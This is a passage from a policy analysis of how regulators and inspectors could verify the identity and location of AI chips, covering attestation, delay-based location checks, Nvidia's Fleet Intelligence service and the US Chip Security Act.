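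Inspectors can partly avoid this problem by starting from the chips they find. Baker distinguishes inspections that look for listed chips from those that look for unlisted ones. For the second type, inspectors count the chips in a server room, pick some at random and look up their identifiers in the register. If 1 per cent of the chips are unlisted, 299 random picks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Inspectors also have to search rooms that supposedly contain no chips, and stop staff from moving hardware during the inspection.

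Sampling helps only at sites that inspectors know about and can enter. Baker found no case of a state diverting a significant quantity of material from a declared site under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, although Iraq and Yugoslavia had planned to. States that wanted weapons built secret facilities instead. The IAEA has investigated such facilities in four countries, and it learned about those in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly from intelligence agencies. Good sampling at declared data centres may similarly push cheats towards undeclared ones.

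Gaming cards are the hardest case because no list of owners exists to sample from. Shops don't generally record who owns a card years later, and people resell them privately. Suppose someone has collected 10,000 RTX 5090s, out of 30 million consumer GPUs in total. At 40 per cent utilisation, those 10,000 cards could complete a run of GPT-4's size in about nine months. By the basic rule, about 8,990 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. But drawing those checks would require a list of owners, and building one would mean registering millions of home computers, which is the kind of monitoring Shavit wanted to avoid.

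## How can an inspector tell that a chip is the one on record?

To check whether a sampled chip is the one in the register, an inspector can have it sign a random number with a secret key stored inside it. This is the best test available today and gives much stronger evidence than a printed serial number. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs can produce such a signature, but its gaming cards are not on the lists of supported products.

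### Labels and built-in numbers

The simplest check is to read the serial number on a card or server and look it up in the register. A match shows only that somebody attached a registered number to a piece of hardware. That hardware might be a cheaper card or, like the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, might not work at all. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to examine labels for signs of tampering and check that the equipment runs.

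A number stored inside the chip is harder to move than a label. The maker can write it permanently during production, for example by burning out tiny fuses in a pattern. The inspector runs a program that reads the number and compares it with the label and the register. This can expose a genuine label on the wrong GPU, and it still works after a workshop has moved the chip to a new board. But the holder usually controls the software that reports the number, and could alter that software to report a false number.

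AMD offers a provenance service that uses such identifiers. A customer scans a barcode or types in a serial number and receives a digitally signed record of the chip's origin, including its factory, production lot, wafer and position on that wafer. AMD can also check a record that someone else presents. The service so far mainly covers AMD's own chips, but AMD plans to add larger assemblies.

The signature shows that the record came from AMD and that nobody has changed it since. It can't show that the number belongs to the chip in front of the inspector, because a counterfeiter could copy a genuine number. The record also ends when the silicon is finished, so it contains nothing about later owners. The records may be more useful at the factory, where an auditor could compare them with a wafer's test results and look for working chips that have no record, like the hundred unreported accelerators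 in the earlier example.

### Attestation with a secret key

During production, the maker puts a secret key in each chip and issues a certificate with a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but producing one takes the secret key. Attestation then has five steps:

1. The inspector's computer sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number, along with measurements of its firmware and settings.
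3. The computer checks the signature and confirms that the certificate came from the maker.
4. The inspector looks up the chip's identity in the register.
5. The computer compares the measurements with the maker's reference values, to see whether anyone has altered the firmware.

The random number prevents the holder from replaying an old reply.

Factories often issue the certificates on the maker's behalf. For its network switches, Nvidia uses a root key to certify a headquarters key, which certifies a key for each factory. The factory keys certify the individual devices. An inspector needs only Nvidia's root certificate to check the whole chain. However, a dishonest factory could certify devices that it never reported, so the inspector still needs to check that a device with a valid certificate is in the register.

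The owner of the chip must not be able to read the secret key, because an owner who could read it could load it onto another chip, which would then answer in place of the original (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025). Nvidia keeps the key on the silicon itself, and removing it would take highly specialised tools, according to James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute (*Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, AI Frontiers, 2025).

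In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Maarten Bron of the test-equipment company Keysight warns that someone might extract the identity of a retired processor and give it to another. Whoever keeps the register should therefore cancel a chip's identity when the owner scraps the chip.

The same article explains why the chipmaker Infineon prefers keys to physical security. In 2020 Infineon looked at programming and testing its chips in isolated secure rooms at a subcontractor, and found that this would turn a $2 chip into a $5 one. It installs a key at the factory instead, which lets customers confirm a chip's origin even without seeing its paperwork.

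A valid signature shows that the registered chip took part in the check, but that chip might be somewhere else. A server could pass the random number to a genuine GPU in another building and return that GPU's reply. The inspector can guard against this by disconnecting the server from outside networks and using a separate computer for the check. Attestation also can't show who owns the chip or what it computed last month.

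A genuine chip can also fail attestation. Nvidia permanently switches off faulty memory channels in some GPUs of the H100's generation so that customers can keep using them. This changes the chip's measurements, so attestation can fail with certain older drivers. A failure is therefore a reason to look more closely, but doesn't by itself show that someone swapped the chip.

Verifiers also depend on the maker for the reference values. Intel's *GPU attestation* describes a service that can check Nvidia GPUs on local equipment but still gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. This dependence should matter little to BIS, but under a treaty, China might not accept a check that relies on data from an American company.

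### Which GPUs support attestation?

Most of Nvidia's lists concern confidential computing, a feature that hides data from the server's operator while the GPU processes it. Confidential computing relies on attestation, so a GPU that supports it can also prove its identity. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* includes the H100, H200, B200 and a server edition of the RTX Pro 6000, a professional graphics card. The table combines this list with Nvidia's description of Fleet Intelligence, its data-centre monitoring service, and with answers on its developer forum.

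| Nvidia product | Main market | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin and Blackwell data-centre GPUs | Data centres | Yes, including in Fleet Intelligence |
| H100 and H200 | Data centres | Yes, but not in Fleet Intelligence |
| A100 | Data centres | Proof of concept only |
| RTX Pro 6000, server edition | Data centres | Yes |
| RTX Pro 6000, workstation editions | Workstations | Unclear |
| GeForce cards, such as the RTX 4090 and 5090 | Games | Not listed |
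| DGX Spark | Desktop AI work | No confidential computing |

The A100 entry comes from a forum answer in *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, which describes that generation's version of the feature as a forerunner of the H100's. Another thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, confirms that Nvidia's small desktop AI computer lacks the feature, although the larger systems of the same generation have it.

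The evidence on whether the workstation cards support attestation is incomplete. NVIDIA's *SDK Compatibility* lists driver requirements for attestation on "RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell platforms" without distinguishing between editions. An overview of NVIDIA's secure hardware by Super Protocol (2026), a vendor, includes the workstation editions, which suggests they may support it.

The RTX 5090 belongs to the Blackwell generation, but Nvidia limits Fleet Intelligence to data-centre products. It is unclear whether the gaming cards lack the necessary hardware or Nvidia has chosen not to support them. Either way, an inspector checking the 31,000 RTX 5090s in the earlier GPT-4 estimate would have to rely on labels and unsigned numbers.

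### Keys from manufacturing variation, and sealed cases

A chip can also derive its key from tiny differences that arise during manufacturing, a technique called a physically unclonable function (PUF). The most common type uses ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell tends to settle at 0 or 1, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. The chip turns this pattern into a key and signs the inspector's random number as before. Because the chip doesn't store the key while the power is off, a thief can't read it then. But O'Gara and colleagues note that this type of PUF doesn't protect the rest of the chip against tampering.

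Another type derives the key from the case around the chip. Every case has slightly different electrical properties, and opening it changes them, so the chip can't recover its key and fails the next attestation. This works without a battery, so the damage would still show up after a long journey. Once the chip is running, the sensors that measure these properties can also detect a break-in and delete the key.

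Tamper-evident packaging is a simpler option. It doesn't stop anyone from opening a device, but opening it leaves damage that an inspector can quickly recognise. For example, an inspector can seal a server and photograph the seal, then compare the seal with the photograph at the next visit and look for cuts or fresh glue. An intact seal suggests that nobody has swapped the parts. It can't show that the right chip was inside when the inspector sealed the server, so the first visit should also include attestation.

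Sealed cases are hard to combine with AI chips. Much of the existing protection was designed for smart cards and other low-power devices, while an AI chip gives off hundreds of watts of heat that a case must let out. Cases also get in the way of repairs and can give false alarms. If each case gave one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 3,250 chips would have one almost every day, and any alarm that deleted a key could interrupt training.

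Component pairing could stop workshops from moving gaming chips to server boards. The chip, memory and board compare identifiers at startup and do not run if the combination has changed. Pairing could also block legitimate repairs unless the maker could approve replacement parts. Hardware changes like this may take several years to reach production and would not help with chips already sold. For those that support it, attestation is the strongest practical check.

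### Getting access to the chip

An inspector also needs a way to reach the chip. Avellar and Grunewald rate five methods.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, only for setup |
| Auditor-directed video | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive |
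| Delay-based location check | High | Not invasive |

These ratings are the authors' judgements, not test results. "High" means that even a well-resourced, state-linked buyer would find the method difficult to evade, while "medium" means that a sophisticated buyer could evade it. The high rating for on-site inspection depends on inspectors doing more than counting boxes and reading labels.

Before an on-site inspection, the company sends the auditor its export licence, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and delivery records. It also names the people who will meet the inspectors, so that they can check credentials at the door. On the day, the inspectors compare a random sample of serial numbers with the inventory and take photographs that record the time and place. Attestation can then confirm the identity of some of the chips.

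A visit can be useful even without a complete list. If a company should have 10,000 GPUs and the building has room or power for only 1,000, inspectors can tell that something is wrong without checking any serial numbers. But visits take a lot of staff time, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them mainly for high-risk exports and for cases where other checks have raised suspicion.

Fixed cameras are better at showing that nobody has removed a rack than at identifying the chips inside it. Nuclear inspectors already use cameras in housings that reveal tampering, and UN inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras to watch missile-engine test stands. The main new danger is that the holder could replace the live feed with synthetic video. To make this harder, each camera can carry its own cryptographic certificate and stand in view of another camera. Laser scanners can add a virtual fence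 around the racks, so a cheat would have to fool two different systems at once.

In an auditor-directed video, the company's staff carry a camera through the data centre while the auditor tells them where to go. The auditor might ask them to hold up a code, open a particular server or show a random selection of serial numbers. Unpredictable requests make it harder to pass off a recording or generated video as live footage. The method suits sites where fixed cameras are impractical, but the auditor sees only what the camera shows and can't physically examine the equipment.

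### Asking for a chip back

Random return requests would let the verifier inspect chips without visiting the owner's site. BIS would draw serial numbers from a register and ask each owner to send in the named chip within 24 to 48 hours. The owner would send it by an established courier, such as FedEx, DHL or UPS, to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would check it and send it back. The short deadline would make it harder to retrieve a chip from another country in time, and the use of an established courier would make it harder to ship the chip from the wrong place.

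A returned chip also allows a better identity check. The staff can put it in their own test server and run attestation there, so the reply can't come from a GPU in another building.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that these requests would add little to data centres' existing work. The replacement rate mentioned earlier, about 0.45 per cent a year, comes from a fleet of 1,056 GPUs, where operators replace roughly five a year. At that rate, they would replace 4,500 a year in a fleet of a million. CNAS's sampling plan would request about 460 chips a year from a fleet that size, a tenth as many.

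The argument holds when the verifier samples few chips, but not when it wants to catch training runs of GPT-3's size, because Shavit's method would then check almost a quarter of the chips every year. The replacement figure comes from a single fleet with very few failures, so replacement rates at other data centres may be quite different.

Removing a working GPU can be more disruptive than replacing a broken one, because it may interrupt a job that would otherwise continue. BIS could lend owners a spare while it checks the original. The offices would need secure storage and staff who can recognise fakes. To limit the cost, Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

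### Measuring distance by delay

A signed reply can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. The verifier sets up landmark servers in known places. A landmark sends a random number to the chip, measures the time until the signed reply arrives and halves it to get the one-way delay. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, which gives a maximum distance of:

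distance in kilometres = 200 × one-way delay in milliseconds

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives an example using a landmark in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo has a one-way delay of 4.665 milliseconds to the landmark, so it can be at most 933 kilometres away from it. A circle of that radius around Osaka includes South Korea but not China. If a smuggler moved the chip to Shanghai, the delay would rise to 24.24 milliseconds and the limit to 4,848 kilometres. The verifier could then rule out neither China nor Japan.

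A short delay is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a long one is only a reason to investigate further, because internet traffic often takes detours and each millisecond the chip spends on signing adds 100 kilometres to the maximum possible distance. In measurements cited by IAPS, messages between Seoul and Shanghai took about as long as messages between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. Landmarks have to be close to the chips to be useful. To rule out Qingdao, a Chinese city about 600 kilometres from Seoul, a landmark in Seoul would need a one-way delay below 3 milliseconds.

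The formula assumes that the signal travels through fibre. A stricter version uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. But for the chip that really is in Tokyo, this version can only establish that it is within 1,400 kilometres of Osaka, a range that includes Shanghai. IAPS applied the stricter limit to real delays and thought it might fail to clear chips in permitted places more than half the time.

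GPS is much more precise, but people can fake its signals cheaply, and the signals may not reach chips inside a data centre. In Semiconductor Engineering, Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida describes another method, in which neighbouring machines contact one another to confirm that they are still together. This would reveal that one server had been removed, but not that the whole group had been moved.

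A well-resourced holder could distort the delays, extract a chip's key or take over a landmark, so a good result is evidence against diversion but does not rule it out.

### What would location checks cost?

IAPS originally estimated that a system to keep chips out of restricted countries would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate a higher cost of up to $1 million to develop the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks.

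The number of landmarks probably explains much of the difference. IAPS expected to need several dozen, at $1,500 to $3,000 each to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Fifty would cost about $375,000 to $1.1 million over three years. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. At IAPS's prices, 500 would cost $1 million to $3.25 million a year to run, which overlaps with the lower end of the newer estimate. Even $12.5 million a year would be about 60 cents for each of the 20.2 million chips in the worldwide estimate.

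Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s, which supports the claim that existing chips can take part without new hardware. But a prototype can't show how often a system with millions of chips would raise false alarms, or how well it would resist a determined smuggler.

### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software to estimate a GPU's location from the time it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. TechInformed relayed that customers would install the software themselves and that the location feature would come first to Blackwell chips. Chinese regulators reportedly asked Nvidia whether such a feature could be used for monitoring, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025). Nvidia said the service was optional and that its GPUs contained no tracking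 hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

The service is now generally available as Fleet Intelligence and is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Nvidia says a program on the customer's servers reports temperature, power use, faults and other data. On Vera Rubin and Blackwell chips, the service also runs attestation daily or on request and shows whether each GPU passed.

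According to Nvidia's description, the released service groups GPUs by the site where the customer enrolled them. The description lists no delay-based location check, so the published features fall short of the system Reuters reported, although Nvidia may add the check later or offer it separately. An optional check would also do little against smugglers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that customers choose whether to use the software, and that someone with diverted chips has a strong reason not to. US lawmakers have proposed making location checks compulsory.

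### Combining the checks

Suppose a GPU leaves California in March, spends six weeks in a Malaysian warehouse and starts work in May. Until it is installed, it has no power or network connection, so it can't respond to a landmark server. While it is travelling, the verifier has to rely on the carrier's tracking data and the shipping papers. In the warehouse, an inspector could open the box and start the GPU in a test server, or BIS could request its return. A case that destroys the key when opened would reveal tampering on the journey, but only after someone switched the GPU on.

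Once the GPU is running, the verifier can check its location every day, whereas cameras and visits cover only particular rooms or moments. The verifier can't check the GPU while it is away for repair, and ordinary location checks don't work on training clusters that some developers keep off the internet for security. A missing reply can therefore have several innocent explanations. A deadline for the first signed reply, such as sixty days after export, would at least ensure that a missing chip couldn't be reported as in storage indefinitely.

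Avellar and Grunewald suggest running location checks continuously, using video for periodic confirmation, and sending inspectors if a site is high-risk or something looks wrong. Location checks would also let inspectors detect smaller losses with the same size of sample. If the checks cleared 95,000 of 100,000 chips, inspectors could sample 299 of the remaining 5,000 and have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 50 chips from that group. If they drew 299 from the whole list instead, they would have the same chance only if 1,000 chips were missing. They would still need to sample some of the cleared chips, in case a smuggler had found a way to pass the location check.

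## Who should run the checks, and which chips should they cover?

Most of the checks described so far are voluntary or exist only as proposals. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require some of them for exported AI chips, was close to becoming law in early December 2026. It would put the Commerce Department in charge and leave out gaming cards. Both choices suit export controls better than they would suit a limit on AI training.

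### What the law requires now

Before an AI chip leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder must file the shipment details electronically. BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officers can read these filings, but the public can't. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the general record-keeping rules don't require logs of the chips a customer has on site. Approved data centres had to keep such logs until BIS abolished their programme in November. US rules therefore don't generally require a data centre in Malaysia to list its chips, although BIS can demand a list as a condition of a licence.

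BIS can review exporters' paperwork, but Avellar and Grunewald found it unclear how systematically it does so. BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own, but an arrest requires an indictment and often an extradition, which the Justice Department handles.

The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, more than twice the $191 million budget that IAPS wanted Congress to increase. Avellar and Grunewald expect the agency to remain short of resources even with that money, so they favour checks that private companies can run.

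Nvidia already demands more from some customers than the law does. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region must enrol in Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service, to become official partners. Partners get preferred access to chips. Nvidia has since announced that it will require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia will use it to verify the identity and location of GPUs during BIS inspections, and will also visit customers after delivery.

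The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, about half a per cent of the estimated 20.2 million chips worldwide. Nvidia has not said what will happen to a customer that refuses to take part.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsor the House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) that by November the Senate had added the bill to its version of the annual defence bill.

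On 3 December, the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to keep the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill, according to unnamed people cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law. At the time of that report, Congress had not published or voted on the final text.

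The people Eastland cites say the bill changed little in the negotiations. The closest public guide is therefore probably a version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered to the House on 28 June. It would require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports or moves within a foreign country. Commerce could accept any of these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
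- periodic signed statements that all the chips are accounted for, mainly from US companies that keep continuous control of them
- location checks using landmark servers
- another method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. It could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user, and make companies in the supply chain provide that information. This would amount to a chip register, but the bill would not require Commerce to create one.

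*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the original bill with the committee's version. Rehman claims no legal expertise but quotes the relevant passages. The table adds the June text.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Reports to BIS when a check fails | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Commerce may require them |
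| First study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The change to the reporting duty matters most for enforcement. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the bill as requiring chipmakers to notify the government of suspected diversion. Under the June text, Commerce could write a rule without that duty, and a chipmaker might not have to report a failed location check to anyone.

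If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have until late July 2027 under the June deadlines to recommend mechanisms, until late September to propose a rule and until the end of December to finish it. Stronger mechanisms could take until the end of 2030. Rehman urges Commerce to move much faster than these deadlines require.

Rehman also objects that the audits only have to be "periodic", which could give owners enough warning to hide a diversion. Commerce could fix this in its own rule by requiring random visits at short notice.

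The bill also would not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States. A US supplier could still sell chips without a location check to a shell company like Hao Global, and the smuggler, as the exporter, would then be responsible for adding one.

### Who should do the checking?

BIS is the obvious choice to run checks for export controls, because it already holds the licence applications and export filings and can punish a company that lies. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would require ten more BIS employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. These employees would write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports.

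Checking samples need not take many people. At CNAS's rate of 1,000 chips per employee per year, the 460 return requests in its plan would take one person about half a year. Getting access abroad is harder, because BIS depends on the host government. BIS would also be a poor choice to check China's compliance with a treaty. Its job includes denying China chips, and an inspector who counts GPUs in a Chinese data centre also learns the centre's location and size.

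Chipmakers and exporters know more than BIS about their customers, and Nvidia can collect data from working chips every day. But they lose sales if they find too many violations. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one" of the GPUs belonging to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for suspected diversion. The count may be correct, but the public has only Nvidia's word for it. Inspectors with no stake in the sale would have to repeat the count before it could settle the dispute.

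Using accredited private auditors could add many inspectors without a large increase in government staff, but no accreditation system exists yet. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could share export filings with auditors through a secure platform. Auditors could inspect chips and also review whether an exporter had properly investigated its customers.

Auditors have a conflict of interest too if the company they inspect chooses and pays them, and the Super Micro case shows how a buyer's hospitality might distract them. BIS could reduce this risk by assigning auditors itself, repeating a random share of their inspections and withdrawing accreditation from those who miss obvious fakes. China would have little reason to accept auditors accredited by BIS. It might accept firms approved by both governments, or pairs of auditors, one chosen by each.

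A consortium of chip-making states could count chips as they are made. With Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands as members, it could monitor TSMC's plants, the main producers of high-bandwidth memory and the sale of ASML's lithography machines. This resembles Belfield's proposed register. The consortium would know how many chips its members produced, but not how many Huawei-designed chips SMIC makes. China would probably see the consortium as a group of suppliers organised against it. That is no great obstacle to export controls, since the members can restrict sales without China's agreement.

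Of these operators, only an international body could plausibly inspect both American and Chinese data centres. A treaty could give inspectors a right to enter and let each government help choose the staff and sampling rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose such a body, with certified outside auditors making the visits. But a member state could delay decisions, and companies would worry about inspectors passing on commercial secrets. The body would also need tips from national intelligence agencies, as the IAEA does, and a rival government might suspect those agencies of planting false leads.

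Avellar and Grunewald argue that export controls could be used to test methods for a later treaty. This is persuasive on the technical side, because a location check or a return request works the same way for either purpose. The Chip Security Act would be a much weaker test of the politics, because other countries would have to accept checks while chips in the United States were exempt, and US companies could vouch for their own chips abroad. Under a treaty, China would want inspectors in those companies' largest data centres.

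### Should gaming cards and home computers count?

Shavit's exemption for consumer devices keeps inspectors away from people's personal computers but lets small training runs go unseen. Exempting a single card makes almost no difference, since one RTX 5090 at 40 per cent utilisation would take about 7,600 years to complete a run of GPT-4's size. The exemption becomes a problem when cards are clustered, because 31,000 of them could finish the same run in ninety days.

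American politicians also seem reluctant to restrict gaming chips. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, on a different chip bill. If the chips were only for playing on an Xbox, he said, he should have no say in how many Nvidia sold.

The table shows which machines each approach would cover. The sequencer is the one that probably contains four A100s, and the 96 cards are the Tsinghua team's cluster. The table uses a performance threshold of 4,800 TPP, whatever the chip's purpose, and a total per site of 12 million TPP, from BIS's November rule.

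| Approach | One RTX 5090 at home | DNA sequencer | 96 RTX 5090s in a laboratory | 31,000 RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chips only (Shavit) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chip Security Act, June text | No | No | No | No |
| Every chip above a performance threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total computing power per site | No | No | No | Yes, unless split among sites |
| Purchases of more than eight chips | No | No | Yes | Yes, unless split into small orders |
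| Fast network switches | No | No | Probably | Probably |

The June text covers chips under 3A090 and related control numbers, but only if their makers design or market them for data centres. It also exempts finished products that are not designed or marketed for data centres, so a sequencer or scanner would not need a location check even with a powerful GPU inside. This exemption is convenient for hospitals and risks little, since removing chips from medical machines would be an expensive way to build a cluster. An ordinary AI server sold to a hospital abroad would still be covered. If the hospital kept patient data on a network without internet access, the exporter would need to arrange an inventory instead of a remote location check.

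#### Registering every powerful chip

A single performance threshold would avoid arguments about what a chip is for. The same duties would apply to a cluster of RTX 5090s as to a cluster of H100s, even if a workshop had rebuilt the 5090s for servers.

The burden would fall mostly on people who will never train a large model. A gamer would have to register a card and report any resale, and a small laboratory would have to do the same for every workstation. Mistakes would also make the register less useful. If it listed a million RTX 5090s and owners sold 2 per cent of them each year without reporting it, 20,000 entries would go out of date annually, twice the number of cards that could complete a GPT-4-size run in nine months. A threshold of 4,800 would still exclude Nvidia's 5090D.

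#### Counting clusters and bulk purchases

A limit on the total at one site avoids nearly all of this. Twelve million TPP is about 1,790 RTX 5090s, far more than a household or a hospital's scanners would contain, and the Tsinghua cluster has only about 5 per cent of that. Large research institutes would have to report, including some that do climate science. BIS's November rule covers only data centres with customers from China and other embargoed countries, whereas a treaty limit would have to apply to everybody.

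An evader could divide the 31,000 cards among 18 sites, each just below the limit, and link them over the internet. Training would be less efficient, so the run would take more cards or more time. The verifier could apply the limit to all of an owner's sites combined, but it would then need to identify the owner behind each company, which smugglers have often hidden.

Monitoring bulk sales could provide a warning before a cluster exists. Extending CNAS's exemption for purchases of eight chips or fewer to gaming cards would exempt almost every household. Shops would have to identify larger buyers, including internet cafés, computer builders and laboratories like the one at Tsinghua. Buying 31,000 cards in lots of eight would take 3,875 purchases, which one buyer would find difficult to make unnoticed at a few shops. A network of resellers could do it more easily, and the rule would miss private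 sales.

#### Controlling network switches

Large training clusters need data-centre switches, which home computers don't. At the Tsinghua team's ratio of one 400-gigabit connection for every eight cards, 31,000 cards would need 3,875 connections. Tracking the switches that provide these connections could reveal a cluster of gaming cards without tracking the cards themselves.

But ordinary data centres and scientific computing centres buy the same equipment, so a sale would be weak evidence of whether the buyer intended to train a model. A large hospital group or a university might have to register its network because of what somebody else could do with it. Developers who train across scattered sites can also manage with slower links. The June text of the Chip Security Act excludes chips whose main function is to route network traffic, so the Act would not provide these records.

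#### Searching for undeclared data centres

A search can find a cluster of smuggled H100s, old A100s or Huawei chips that isn't on any list, whereas all the other approaches depend on somebody reporting a chip, a sale or a site. It also leaves households alone if it focuses on large users of electricity. The main objection is that moderate clusters look ordinary from outside. Including an extra 50% for cooling and other components, 3,250 H100s would draw about 3.4 megawatts, which a factory or a large hospital might also use. A search based on power consumption would therefore raise false alarms, and following them up would mean entering buildings that contain no such cluster.

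Tips from employees could narrow the search. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines resulting from their information. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill had passed the Senate and still needed the House's approval. Such rewards might work well against schemes that involve many people, such as the alleged preparation of thousands of dummy servers in the Super Micro case, which helpers could have reported. They would work less well against a shell company that can't pay a fine, or in a country where reporting a government project is dangerous.

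For export controls, registering data-centre chips and limiting the total at each site seem a better trade-off than registering gamers. Together, these measures would cover the hardware that smugglers have preferred and the largest clusters of gaming cards. A treaty body would also need to search for undeclared sites, because it would have to account for unreported clusters.

### Objections from chipmakers and foreign buyers

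The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him otherwise in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview with MIT Technology Review in which he recalls their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated the underlying technology on H100s and already used it commercially. Nvidia's decision to require its own tracking software abroad is further evidence that the task is feasible, though no public test has shown how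 well it resists smugglers.

The cost is less certain. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the bill's burden on private companies is below $214 million a year, the level above which US law calls for special attention. That estimate covers only the cost of supplying information to the government. The office does not count new conditions on export licences as such a burden, so it leaves out much of what chipmakers might spend on the mechanisms. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group, found that checking location by signal was the cheapest option.

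Nvidia also argues that location checks aren't foolproof. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software is easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware, but replies that a large smuggling project would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. This is a good reply if each chip's location has to be faked separately, but a weaker one if a single trick works on all of them, as it might if somebody took over a landmark server.

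A more basic objection is that there is little smuggling to stop, but the amount is uncertain. In October, Nvidia called the diversion found by authorities and the press a drop in the ocean compared with the computing power China already has. Epoch AI's median estimate, which includes undetected smuggling, is that smuggled chips provide about a third of all the computing power in China. That estimate could be badly wrong, but checks on exported chips would help to show how much smuggling there is.

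#### Security and surveillance

Nvidia says it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. AI Frontiers recounts that critics of location checks have compared them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal for an encryption chip that would let the authorities read people's messages. The comparison is loose, because a location check needs the chip's identity and the delay of its reply, not the customer's data. But the worry about security flaws is reasonable, because every program that answers messages from outside gives attackers something new to examine.

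The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill explicitly forbids backdoors and kill switches. This overstates the June text, which says only that nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a kill switch or a mechanism that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. The text doesn't forbid chipmakers from building either, and it leaves Commerce's other powers intact. It does tell Commerce to prioritize security and confidentiality when considering stronger mechanisms.

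Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to confirm that they have a valid licence before going online. A chip that failed to get permission might stop working, which is much closer to the kill switch that Nvidia fears. The present bill has no such requirement, but foreign buyers may suspect that it is a first step.

In DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the trade group ITI objected to the bill's earlier mention of "workload verification methods". It warned that foreign customers would fear having to tell the US government what they were computing. The June text drops that phrase, and the mechanisms it lists concern where chips are. However, it requires Commerce to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use", which could bring the idea back. A hospital or a company with trade secrets would find it much easier to accept a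 list of its chips than a record of what it computes on them. Verifying a limit on training would need some evidence of that computing, so ITI's objection would be stronger against a treaty with such a limit than against the export bill.

#### Lost sales and other suppliers

ITI says that unfounded concerns about security and reliability have led some countries to look for replacements for American software and others to move to ban government use of certain US software. Compulsory tracking could likewise push buyers away from American chips. That would also weaken verification, because customers who switched to Huawei would leave the American register.

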